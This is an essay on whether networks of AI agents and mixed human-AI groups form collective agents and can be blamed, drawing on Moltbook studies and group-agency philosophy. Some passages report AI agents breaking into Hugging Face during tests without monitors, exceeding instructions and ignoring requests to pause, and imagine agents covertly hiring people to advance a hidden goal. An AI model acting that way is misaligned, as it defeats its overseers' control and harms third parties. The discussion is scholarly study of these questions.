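Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments on Moltbook and found that its threads, votes and communities mostly did not function as they do on human sites. In 86% of the discussions, no comment received a reply, and 91% of authors never commented under their own posts. When one agent commented on another's post, the other commented on one of the first agent's posts in about 3% of cases, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

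They also used software to classify how comments related to what came before. About 65% had no argumentative connection to it, and only 0.01% disagreed with it. The disagreement rate is directly relevant to the third sign, because agents that almost never disagree can hardly correct one another. The software may have missed polite corrections, but disagreement would still be rare unless it missed hundreds for each one it found.

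*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook and found that a few accounts and posts attracted most of the activity and that attention faded with time, much as on human sites. These patterns describe how attention spreads and could also appear on a site full of spam, so they don't establish that the network has intelligence of its own.

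Lu and colleagues blame the shape of the conversations. A few central accounts draw comments from agents that never address each other, so the threads work more like broadcasts than group discussions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, had seen the same hubs about five days after the launch. Lu and colleagues found the pattern no weaker among agents whose human operators they could identify, which suggests that those people did little to change how the conversations ran. Their larger claim is that the shape of the network limits collective behaviour, but the simulations behind it track how a norm spreads, and a group can adopt a norm without solving a problem.

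### Whether the agents changed one another

If a network has a memory, interactions within it should have some lasting effect on its members. Li, Li and Zhou tested this by comparing what an agent posted before and after it commented on someone else's post. The agent's later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than to a random one from the same day, so the comparison showed no sign of influence. Agents also did not move towards the subjects that had won them approval in votes. The researchers then published 45 posts of their own asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 drew comments, and only one drew references to accounts or posts that existed.

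Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the records of 148,000 agents. They report that agents respond strongly to social rewards, citing the many that published more after their most popular post than before it. The two results are compatible, since this one concerns how much agents post and the other concerns what they post about. The evidence for rewards is weaker, though, because an agent whose most popular post came early, when the site was new and attention was plentiful, would show the same pattern without responding to votes. The evidence against influence is also incomplete, because an agent could learn a useful fact from a thread without changing its general subject matter.

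Feng and colleagues also found something like error correction. On 9 February, 96% of new posts were machine-readable orders in a token-trading scheme. Agents elsewhere on the site objected, and 305 of the 886 posts that discussed the scheme were complaints. There is no evidence that the complaints stopped anything, and the limited correction that did occur came mostly from the people who ran the site. On 14 February, Moltbook instructed agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the largest community, and the daily number of such posts there fell by 83%. However, other posts fell as well, and cryptocurrency still made up more than a third of the community.

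### The people behind the agents

Researchers disagree on whether people were involved at all. Li and colleagues state that no human users took part in the interaction, and Feng and colleagues describe humans as passive observers. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

Even the number of people behind the agents is uncertain. The security firm Wiz reported about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million registered agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found nearly 107,000 owners on X, almost all with only one agent each. Wiz's count covers all registrations, while the other covers only profiles with a linked owner, so a small number of people may have registered huge numbers of agents that seldom posted.

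Ning Li tried to detect human involvement from the timing of agents' posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, so Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Three gaps of four hours each score 0. Gaps of one, one and ten hours have the same average but score above 1. Li treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that the agent acted alone and scores above 1 as a sign that a person stepped in. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% scored below 0.5 and 55% scored above 1. The remaining 82% of all accounts on the site had posted too rarely to classify.

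Zerhoudi and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. They found that 99 of the 100 most active accounts were irregular, and took this as a sign of automation because the accounts acted in bursts that were often less than a second apart. Both interpretations could be right about different accounts, since an owner who prompts an agent on a whim and a script that runs in bursts both produce irregular activity. The 55% is therefore a poor estimate of how many agents had human help.

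*Behind the Prompt* (2026) explains that posts alone cannot show whether an agent wrote them unprompted, because an owner can privately tell an agent to write anything it might have written on its own, and the posts would look identical. A 44-hour shutdown might have settled the question, because owners had to log their agents in again afterwards. But Ning Li says in one place that the irregular accounts came back first and in another that the regular ones did.

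Ning Li's case is stronger for the posts that made headlines. Li traced six themes, including the crustacean religion and the claims of consciousness, to the accounts that first raised them, and none of the six began with a clearly regular account. At least one theme came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents talk about helping "your human". These findings undercut the headlines, which treated the posts as ideas that agents had developed among themselves, but they don't identify who wrote any particular post.

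Most owners probably did their part before the conversation began. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how people write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting, though some give the agent much more latitude than others. Like Ben, these owners shaped the agent but take no part in what it does today. An owner who types a post and has the agent publish it is the post's author, and one who prompts the agent now and then is part of the process at those times. Nobody has a reliable count of how many owners fall into each group.

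The people who wrote Moltbook's own instructions to agents have the most visible influence on what the agents do. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived versions of the instructions and compared the agents' behaviour before and after six changes. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell from 33 to 4. When it told agents not to post just because time had passed, daily posts fell by almost half. Other instructions had little effect. Agents told to give top priority to activity on their own posts commented there no more often than before, at least in the four days of available data.

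Zerhoudi and colleagues had no control group, and some changes happened at the same time, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, a drop from 33 actions to 4 is hard to attribute to chance. If Moltbook's staff added the cryptocurrency rule because of the flood of token posts, they also pass the two-way test for being part of a system, because they and the agents changed each other's behaviour. That system ran a website, but Moltbook has not yet been shown to do any thinking of its own.

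### An analogy that works both ways

None of this rules out collective intelligence among future agents. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a blog post by the network scientist Petter Holme, disputes that prospect in reply to the essay by Evans and colleagues. Holme takes their argument to be that people together solve problems that no individual could, so agents that socialise will do the same. He objects that groups also make people stupid, and that science now yields less per unit of effort, which suggests that collective intelligence does not keep growing with group size. For all anyone knows, collective intelligence and collective stupidity might balance, leaving people and agents facing the same limit.

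Holme argues that an analogy with human society supports the gloomy story as well as the hopeful one, and he concedes that he has just used such an analogy himself. He doesn't claim that the gloomy story is true, and he would rather researchers found out which one is before they went further. He also distrusts promises of a breakthrough from people with a stake in it. His objection to the analogy succeeds, but it doesn't apply to any evidence from observing agents at work.

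### Networks with a task

*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) contrasts Moltbook with two incidents in which agents faced a hard task and had a real stake in the outcome, and proposes that Moltbook lacked a task worth coordinating around. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit this account. They shared a message board, and METR judged that they probably outdid any single agent, which is decent evidence for the first two signs. Their human creators set the task but took no part in the exchange. The comparison with Moltbook is not controlled, however, because these agents came from one company and worked on the same kind of test, whereas Moltbook's agents had thousands of owners and no common purpose.

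Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, arrangement and task, giving them all the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents could look into separate questions at the same time, a team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%. Agents in teams had to use part of their computing budget to communicate, and this brought little benefit when the work could not be divided.

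These results are close to what Theiner and colleagues had in mind, because the same models gained or lost ability depending on how the researchers arranged them. They also give some support to Tomašev and colleagues' idea of a patchwork intelligence, but only for work that splits into parts. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better. People designed each team but stood aside while it ran, so they built whatever intelligence it had without being part of it.

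Adding a person to the group does not reliably help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Combinations also gained when the person alone was better than the AI, perhaps because such people could tell when to trust it.

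The experiments mostly involved older systems and one person at a time, so they provide little evidence about large networks. But Dana makes decisions with a single agent, which is the kind of case they cover. If the agent already judges orders better than she does, her careful reading may make the hospital's decisions worse, even though it gives her a real part in them. She would improve them if she knew something the agent did not, such as that the distributor's reserve was safe.

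## When a group counts as an agent

Traders in a market can jointly work out a price without acting as one agent, because the market has no goal. If frost damages the coffee crop and the new price ruins half the cafés in a city, no part of the market treats that as a failure and tries something else. A coffee company that missed its sales target, by contrast, would change its plans. This matters in practice because a hospital can bargain with a company or hold it to a promise, but it cannot do either with a market.

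### Beliefs, goals and action

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed one of the best-known accounts of group agents. They begin with what any agent needs and then ask whether a group can have it. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, gives three conditions:

1. The system has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
2. It has states that represent how things should be, which serve as its goals.
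3. It can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in the light of those beliefs.

On this account, a state counts as a belief or a goal because of the function it serves. A company's belief that a supplier is unreliable might consist of an entry in a register that its buyers must check before they order. Robots can meet the conditions for agency, and so can a company, a court or a country, even if, as List tentatively argues, such groups have no conscious experience. The shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket at noon do not meet them. A thermostat meets them in a minimal sense, since it registers the temperature and turns on the heating to reach a target, but List sees little benefit in calling it an agent when a mechanical explanation is simpler.

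In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) adds that an agent must be able to pursue its goals in varied circumstances. People on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together, but Pettit denies that they are a group agent, because nothing about the group determines what it would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead. A lifeguard service could work out what to do because it has procedures for making new plans, and it would still have them after all its current staff had left.

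Such a group needs some way of settling what it believes and wants. In the simplest method, which Pettit takes from Thomas Hobbes, the members accept one person as their spokesperson, and whatever that person declares as the group's view becomes its view. A group can also form its view through a procedure such as voting, and that view can then differ from the views of its members.

### How a group can hold a view that its members reject

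Suppose the hospital replaces Dana's approval with a vote by a panel of three: Dana, a ward manager and the purchasing agent. They agree that the hospital should order now if stock is low and the supplier is reliable, but not otherwise. They vote as follows.

| Member | Stock is low | The supplier is reliable | Order now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dana | Yes | No | No |
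| Ward manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The panel accepts that stock is low and that the supplier is reliable, but votes against an order that its own rule requires. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

The panel could vote only on the order. It would then buy nothing, but its majority views on stock and the supplier would not justify that decision. Or it could vote only on those two questions and let the rule decide. The hospital would then order, although two of the three members, including both humans, think it should not. If the panel added a third condition, such as a fair price, it could even place an order that every member opposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes such a case, in which three colleagues travelling to a conference decide to take a train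 that each thinks they should not take.

List and Pettit proved that the difficulty is general. No voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it accepts every pattern of consistent individual votes, gives each member equal weight, and settles every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. To stay consistent, a group must relax one of these requirements, for example by letting its earlier conclusions decide later questions. Pettit takes this as evidence that some groups have minds of their own. On his view, the hospital's order makes sense given its earlier conclusions about stock and the supplier, but not given what most of the panel thought about ordering.

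### Shared intentions and strangers

Other philosophers begin with people who act together and ask what connects their actions. In an example by John Searle, picnickers scattered around a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. In another case, dancers make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle thinks the difference lies in their intentions. Each dancer has a "we-intention", a thought of the form "we are doing this", which Searle holds is not built up from thoughts about what each person does alone.

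Searle also imagines business graduates who have all been taught that people help humanity by pursuing their own profit. Each sets out to help humanity by getting rich, knowing that the others believe the same, yet they do not seem to be acting together. A programmer who publishes tools hoping that everyone's separate work will add up to a larger intelligence is in much the same position.

Michael Bratman tries to explain shared intention through ordinary individual intentions. Two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it together and that their plans for painting it are compatible. They do not share this intention if one insists on green and the other insists on purple. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, limits the account to small groups with nobody in charge, so it covers two people singing a duet but not an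 orchestra with a conductor.

Margaret Gilbert bases shared action on a joint commitment, which people create by openly showing one another that they are ready to act together. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack races ahead, Sue is entitled to complain. On Gilbert's view, neither can withdraw from the walk without the other's agreement. In *Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert, 2009), she maintains that her approach also works for larger groups.

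Ana and Dana don't share an intention on any of these accounts, because they have never heard of each other. Searle allows that someone could have a we-intention while alone, or even while hallucinating a companion, but the intention is shared only if other people have it too. Bratman's account requires a joint plan that their individual plans fit into, and they have none. Gilbert's requires a commitment to each other, which they have not made, so Dana has no standing as a partner to complain if Ana stops maintaining her tool. Chen and Dana, who work at the same hospital, could easily share an intention to keep its wards supplied.

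The lack of a shared intention does not prove that there is no group agent. List holds that acting together is not enough to make one, as the beach rescuers show, and is not strictly necessary either. A country, for example, can pursue a goal through people who do not share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student whose rocket research helps the United States in its space race with the Soviet Union, but who does not care who wins and only wants a career and a way to pay the mortgage.

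Pettit requires less of a group's members than Bratman or Gilbert does. Members must go along with what the group requires of them and at least foresee that they are contributing to what it does, but they need not share its goals or even join willingly, since a worker may take a job only to avoid starvation. A clerk who works only for the wages therefore counts as a member of the hospital. Ana does not, because she knows that somebody may use her tool but has not accepted a role in any hospital's decisions.

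Pettit argues that people see themselves as answerable for their actions, so they cannot form a group agent automatically, as birds might by flocking. This is a good reason not to call an unwitting contributor a member, but a group agent could still use such people. If a set of AI agents had a goal of its own and hired people through RentAHuman for small jobs that seemed unrelated, those workers could advance the goal without belonging to the group.

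### The case for calling it shorthand

Individualists reply that talk of group agents is only shorthand. When someone says the hospital decided to order gloves, all that happened is that three members voted and some staff followed a procedure. The discursive dilemma seems to create a gap between the members and the group only because it leaves out some of what the members want. Dana thinks the order is unwise, but she also wants the panel to keep to its rule. An explanation that includes both attitudes may not have to attribute a mind to the hospital.

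Members can also manipulate the procedure. If Dana wants to stop the order, she can vote that stock is not low, even though she believes it is. The ward manager sincerely votes the same way, so the panel concludes that stock is not low and orders nothing, although Dana and the agent both judged it to be low. Anyone who treated the hospital as a single mind would look for the evidence that misled it and find none, because the conclusion resulted from Dana's insincere vote.

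List argues that we should provisionally accept the existence of whatever our best scientific theories refer to. Some of the best theories in the social sciences, such as the economic theory of the firm, treat companies as agents with goals, so List concludes that we should provisionally accept that group agents exist. An individualist can answer that economists also use convenient approximations, and that a theory can refer to a firm's goals even if those goals aren't real.

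The individualist has the better case for explaining a single vote, but an explanation based on Dana's tactics is useless for prediction once Dana has left. Someone who knows the hospital's budget, its ordering rule and its duty to keep wards supplied may be able to predict its purchases for years, even as the panel's members change. If the shorthand can be used to predict correctly what a group will do as its circumstances change, it describes something about how the group works, whether or not that should be called a mind.

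### A test based on prediction

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn this idea into a mathematical test. They treat a group as a collective agent to the extent that modelling it as one goal-directed agent predicts its behaviour, including how it responds when someone changes its circumstances. The test does not require members to have any particular thoughts about one another.

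The test relies on causal abstraction, a way of checking whether a simple model of a system is faithful to a detailed one. A detailed model of the hospital might include every ward, budget and vote. A simple model might contain only a supplier and a single buyer called "the hospital", which has a goal. To compare the two, a researcher needs a translation that matches states of one model with states of the other, and changes to one with changes to the other.

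The researcher then makes a change in the detailed model, such as cutting the budgets of three wards, sees what the hospital orders, and translates that order into the simple model. The researcher also translates the cut itself into the simple model, where the buyer now has less to spend, and sees what the buyer orders. If the two orders match for every change that the translation covers, the simple model is a valid abstraction. If the buyer also responds to each change in the way that best serves its goal, the people and machines at the hospital form a collective agent.

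If every outcome satisfied a goal equally well, almost anything could count as an agent pursuing it, even a stone. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its way of acting changes in at least some circumstances.

A common design in machine learning, the actor-critic system, shows how a pair can have a goal that neither part has. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic's only aim is to predict accurately, while the actor's is to get a high score from the critic. Suppose one action earns a reward 40% of the time and another earns it 60% of the time. The critic learns these rates, and the actor chooses the second action. If an engineer swaps the rates, the critic learns the new ones and the actor switches to the first action. Both times, the pair does what a single agent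 seeking reward would do. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for a one-step version of the design, whatever the rewards.

Agents that share a goal, by contrast, may still fail to act as one. Suppose two purchasing agents both want the largest discount for a group of hospitals. They get 1% off if both use a local supplier, 2% if both use a national one, and nothing if they use different suppliers. If both are using the local supplier, they may stay there, because switching alone would lose the discount. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the national supplier. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a pair with payoffs like these fails the test when each agent takes the other's choice as given, but passes when each expects the other to adapt. The members therefore need a way to coordinate their choices as well as a shared goal.

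### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated world of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's total pollution, and the size of both effects varies from person to person. The researchers reduced the benefit that citizens got from pollution, as a tax might, and calculated how the countries would then vote. They wanted to know whether a simpler model, in which each country was a single agent with its own preferences, would predict the same results.

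The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate the citizens' preferences into a country's preferences. They then tested its predictions on 500 new changes against a baseline that assumed pollution would stay at its original level. The errors below are averages for the predicted pollution levels, summed over the five countries.

| Voting rule | How each country decides | Model's error | Baseline error | Improvement |
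|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | The country adopts the middle preference | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The result for the median vote is the most informative. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, the countries were bound to fit the model, because the citizens' combined preferences have the same mathematical form as a country's preferences in the model. The median vote didn't guarantee a fit, but the model still removed nearly nine-tenths of the error. So a country can behave much like a single agent even when its citizens disagree about what it should do.

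Under the random dictator rule, a country's choice depends heavily on which citizen is drawn. The baseline error was almost four times as large as under the other rules, so any model that predicted a single figure would have done poorly. The network did poorly and found no useful translation, but one may still exist.

The baseline is also easy to beat, since it assumes that nothing changes. The simulation shows that a model with goals can predict well, but not that it predicts better than one without goals, such as a formula fitted to past votes. As with List's thermostat, calling a country an agent adds little if a mechanical description predicts its behaviour just as well.

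Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a proposition that can rule out collective agency, given three conditions:

1. Each member follows a fixed rule. It may react to what it observes, but it never changes how it reacts when the rest of the system changes.
2. The simple model keeps every distinction among the observations that the group acts on.
3. Every situation in the simple model corresponds to one that someone could bring about in the detailed model.

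A group that meets all three conditions cannot be a non-trivial agent. A non-trivial agent would change its rule in some circumstances, but if no member ever revises its rule, the group's combined rule never changes either. For example, the smoke alarms in an office building would still ring at the first sign of smoke even if a wiring fault made the noise lock the exits. An agent that wanted people to escape, and knew about the fault, would stop ringing.

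The simulation is a proof of concept, and Jørgensen and colleagues have not yet applied the method to a real network of AI agents. One use they suggest is checking whether AI systems that are supposed to debate each other before a human judge are in fact working together.

### People and machines as one agent

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (*Philosophies*, 2025) argues that people and AI systems can together form a collective agent even though the AI is not conscious. It proposes three criteria. Goal alignment means that the human and machine parts work towards the same ends. To meet this criterion, the machine only has to follow the values people specify reliably. Functional complementarity means that each part supplies something the other lacks, as when a doctor understands a patient's circumstances and a program finds patterns in the scans. Stable interaction means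 that the parts keep adjusting to each other.

The article applies these criteria to two imagined cases. A stock-trading system of several AI programs is not a collective agent, because the programs share data but have no common goal. A rescue team of human operators and drones does qualify when, during a flood, it departs from its protocol to evacuate people sooner.

List's conditions support the article's claim that a collective agent does not need consciousness. But the three criteria fit a person with a good tool equally well. The article holds that people keep control over the system's goals. If they do, it is hard to see why those goals belong to the whole system and not just to the people. A radiologist and a program that have learned each other's habits may diagnose better together than either does alone, but they form a new agent only if the pair has beliefs or goals that are not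 simply the radiologist's. The hospital panel shows how a group could come to have such beliefs, but none of the three criteria requires a group to have them. Complementarity also seems unnecessary, because three judges with the same training and skills can form a court.

The article adds a stricter requirement, strong equivalence, which is met only when continuous two-way feedback links the human and machine processes so closely that they become a single system. A program that merely matches a person's results has only weak equivalence. The requirement is meant to prevent cognitive bloat by excluding, for example, a search engine that a scholar consults. But it also means that a doctor and diagnostic software, one of the article's own main examples, are not a collective agent. According to the article, such software can closely match doctors' recommendations but lacks strong equivalence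 because it cannot understand a patient's emotions or ethical dilemmas. The article concedes that strong equivalence is still hard to measure accurately.

### A firm, ten hospitals and an open network

Suppose the distributor that sells the gloves is a company whose AI agents forecast demand and set prices. The company meets List and Pettit's conditions because it has targets, forecasts, a board that speaks for it and procedures for changing its plans. It would probably do well on the behavioural test too, because a model of a profit-seeking company would give a fair idea of how it would respond if its costs rose. The company would be a group agent even without the AI agents.

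It is less clear whether the AI agents are members. If they are, the company is a mixed group, meaning a group agent with both human and AI members. An AI agent whose forecasts go to a manager for approval looks more like equipment. If its forecast becomes the company's forecast without anyone's approval, the agent helps determine what the company believes, as the purchasing agent does by voting on the hospital panel. That is a good reason to count it as a member on List's approach, which defines agents by what they do. Pettit's requirement that members knowingly go along with the group is harder to apply. A language model can represent the fact that its forecast will guide the company, but it is debatable whether that amounts to accepting a role.

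Each hospital is a group agent for the same reasons the distributor is, and Dana is a member of her hospital. She is still a member even if she approves every order without reading it, because she has accepted her role and knows that her approvals allow the hospital to buy things. An approver can therefore belong to a group agent without being part of the thinking behind its decisions. Conversely, an outside expert Chen calls about a strange order could take part in that decision without becoming a member of the hospital.

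The ten hospitals together are not a group agent. They have no common procedure for setting goals, and nobody speaks for all of them. A single buyer trying to keep all ten supplied would have ordered about 1,000 boxes in the second week, but the hospitals ordered 1,900.

Treating the ten as one agent whose goal is to hoard gloves fits what happened in the second week, but it may not predict how the hospitals would respond to an intervention. If the purchasing agents learned that the earlier increase came from one busy ward, they would probably go back to ordering 100 boxes each, whereas a hoarder would keep buying. If Ben's software instead follows a fixed rule, such as doubling the order whenever the reserve falls, the news about the ward would change nothing. In that case the proposition applies, and the ten agents cannot together be a non-trivial agent, as long as the simple model meets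 the other two conditions.

Moltbook, an open network, does no better. Its agents have no common goal, and they ignored most of the problems that researchers posted, so modelling the site as a single problem-solver would have predicted its behaviour badly. The instructions that Moltbook's staff write for the agents are the nearest thing to a voice for the whole network, but only some of them changed what the agents did. The company that runs the site may well be a group agent, but its influence over the agents is more like a supermarket's influence over its shoppers than a board's authority over its staff.

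The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a harder case. They shared a project, but that is not enough to make them one agent. A better test would be to block their current plan and leave open a new one that could succeed only if many of them changed course together. Their coordinator's assignments suggest that they might have managed this, but they also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, which suggests that they would have responded less well than a single agent. Neither METR nor OpenAI has reported such an experiment.

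If an open network did pass the behavioural test, Ana's tool could be helping a collective agent to act without her knowing that the agent existed. The test would not exclude her, since it does not depend on what contributors know or intend. By Pettit's standard, she would be a supplier to that agent but not a member of it.

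## Whether a group of humans and AI systems can be blamed

Something can be an agent without being blameworthy. A dog has goals and acts on them, but few people think it does wrong when it ruins a carpet. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List asks what else a company or an AI system would need to be blameworthy. He treats the two together because he sees a group agent as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics. He argues that if a company can deserve blame, a machine could in principle deserve it too.

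### Three conditions for blame

List borrows an example from Pettit. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Theorists of group agency often argue that the company itself should bear responsibility in such cases. List agrees, but he warns that wanting someone to blame does not make anything blameworthy, since a hurricane can also do great damage with little human fault. On his account, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions:

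1. Moral agency: it can judge which of its choices are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements.
2. Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
3. Control: it can choose between its options.

Many companies have ethics committees and compliance departments that help them meet the first condition. Pettit calls such agents "conversable", because people can challenge their conduct with moral reasons and get reasons in reply. List accepts that a company may be conversable only because its human members are, but he thinks this doesn't matter as long as the company as a whole responds to the reasons.

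In the original glove shortage, Dana's hospital had moral agency and control, but it did not know what the other nine hospitals were ordering. Whether it was to blame depends on how easily it could have found out. If one call to the distributor would have revealed the false alarm, its ignorance is a poor excuse. List's conditions do not apply to the ten hospitals as a group, because the group is not an agent.

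A case without this uncertainty makes a better test. Suppose the distributor has 300 boxes of gloves left and tells every buyer that a nearby dialysis clinic will have to turn patients away unless it gets 100 boxes. Dana's hospital already has enough for two weeks. Its purchasing agent, which has instructions to build up stock, orders all 300, and the clinic closes for a week. If a human buyer had done this knowingly, most people would blame both the buyer and the hospital.

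### Moral machines, or someone to pay

List proposes that regulators allow powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if their structures make them fit to be held responsible. He suggests allowing autonomous AI systems in such settings only if they meet the three conditions themselves or a legal representative takes full responsibility for them. Engineers might try to build a moral system by programming rules into it or by training it on examples of good decisions. Rules are easier to verify in advance, but moral philosophers have never written down a complete set. Training may come closer to human judgement, but it is harder to check.

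Where building a moral machine is unrealistic, List would consider strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm the system does, even if they were not at fault. He expects this to encourage people to make systems safer and buy insurance. He also wants to stop people from handing risky decisions to a machine and then escaping responsibility by saying "the algorithm did it".

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's paper, rejects both options. It argues that requiring AI to have moral agency would keep useful tools from patients. A diagnostic program without moral agency might make fewer mistakes than doctors, and regulators could still test it and withdraw it if it became dangerous. The comment also describes AI that can reason as largely conceptual. This is no longer true, but the point about diagnosis does not depend on it.

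The comment objects to liability transfer because List turned to group and machine responsibility when individuals were not fully responsible, yet strict liability would make some of those individuals legally responsible for everything. Directors agree to answer for a company when they join its board, and they have some control over it. Nobody has a comparable relationship with a program that keeps changing after it is sold. The comment argues instead for no-fault insurance, which would compensate injured patients without identifying who was at fault.

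The comment is right that compensation does not require a culprit. Its charge of unfairness is less convincing when the company that pays also profits from the system and can insure against the cost, because paying for harm does not mean accepting blame for it. Insurance also leaves open whether the hospital did wrong when it took the clinic's gloves. Neither List nor the comment discusses groups that have both human and AI members.

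### The argument from moral grasp

The philosopher David Storrs-Fox (2024), in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, takes up that case. He begins with Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite known risks. Many people made mistakes, but each person's share of the blame might be small. Storrs-Fox thinks that only the group, in this case the British state, was fully culpable for the harm. He then asks whether that would still be true if AI agents had filled many of the jobs. His argument runs as follows:

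1. An agent can be culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters, which a dog lacks.
2. AI systems, at least for now and in the near future, lack it too.
3. A group can have this grasp through its human members, and it does not lose it just because AI agents join.
4. An agent is culpable for a particular action only if it was able to bring its moral grasp to bear on that action.
5. A mixed group can do this only if humans play a suitable role in bringing the action about.
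6. So a mixed group without humans in the right places is not culpable for what it does, however bad the action is.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. A surgeon knows that it is wrong to injure a patient, but nobody blames her if an unforeseeable seizure jerks her hand, because her moral understanding could not affect the movement. Similarly, a hospital full of conscientious doctors may have no way for their moral understanding to affect an order for gloves.

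The human members of a mixed group may not form a group that can be blamed separately from the machines. Storrs-Fox compares them to the left-handed employees of a company, who are probably not a group agent because they have no goals of their own as a group and do nothing together except as part of the company. Replacing all the right-handed employees with AI agents would not turn the left-handed ones into a group agent. The people in a mixed group may likewise lack separate goals and joint actions, in which case the mixed group is the only group to blame.

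A human-only group will sometimes be available to blame, but not always. A hospital's board meets, votes and sets goals, so it could be a group agent even if machines did most of the hospital's work. Critics could then blame the board for how it supervised the purchasing agent. But the board did not order the gloves, and if the order itself was wrong, blaming the board for poor supervision does not account for that wrong.

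Storrs-Fox promised to explain in a later post exactly which roles humans must fill. In July 2025, at the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, he spoke on whether a mixed group can be blameworthy. His website lists a paper on group agency and AI as under review. Until the full account appears, readers have to work out from cases what counts as a suitable role.

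### Moving Dana

Suppose first that Dana reviews every order. If she reads about the clinic and approves the order anyway, the hospital was clearly able to apply its moral understanding to the order. The same is true if she approves the order unread, because the fourth step requires only the ability, and reading orders was her job. So the hospital can be open to blame for an order even if its approver contributed nothing to the thinking behind it. But the hospital has this ability only if Dana has a real chance to read the orders. If it sends her 2,000 in an eight-hour day, she has about 14 seconds for each, and her review may give the hospital no more moral control than if she were absent.

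Now suppose that Dana writes a purchasing policy once a year and never sees an order. The hospital could still be culpable for some orders placed under the policy. Companies made up only of humans also act through standing rules, and a landlord whose software evicts tenants on Christmas Day is not excused because nobody checked the date. Dana could have foreseen that supplies would run short one day and written a rule about buying stock that others urgently need. Through that rule, the hospital could have applied her moral understanding to this order. It could not have done so if the harm had come about in a way that nobody could have predicted.

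Finally, suppose that the hospital removes Dana and lets the agent buy anything, without a policy or supervision. On Storrs-Fox's argument, the hospital is probably not culpable for taking the clinic's gloves. It may still be culpable for removing Dana, because people made that decision and could have considered the risks. Similarly, a driver who falls asleep and hits a pedestrian did wrong by setting out tired, which is a different wrong from hitting someone on purpose.

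The break-in at Hugging Face resembles this last version. No person took part in the attack, so OpenAI had little chance to apply anyone's moral judgement to it while it went unnoticed. By Storrs-Fox's reasoning, the clearer targets for blame are the company's decision to run the tests without its usual monitors and the advice not to stop the June run. It is also doubtful that the agents were acting as members of OpenAI, since the attack went beyond their instructions.

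### When a group makes itself unable to care

If removing Dana frees the hospital from blame for its orders, a cynical hospital has a reason to remove her. Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, challenges the fourth step, which makes this possible. He imagines ACME Co., whose founders designed its procedures so that it can never consider the environment as a reason for doing anything. The company destroys a forest and pollutes the water of the people living there. It could not have taken their interests into account as the fourth step requires, yet many people would still blame it for being so indifferent.

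Defenders of the fourth step could say that the company is to blame only for adopting those procedures. Piovarchy replies that the villagers blame ACME for poisoning their water, and that the old decision about procedures is at most an additional wrong. He compares the company to someone who tries heroin once, knowing that it might be addictive. That one bad choice doesn't make the person fully to blame for everything the addiction later leads to.

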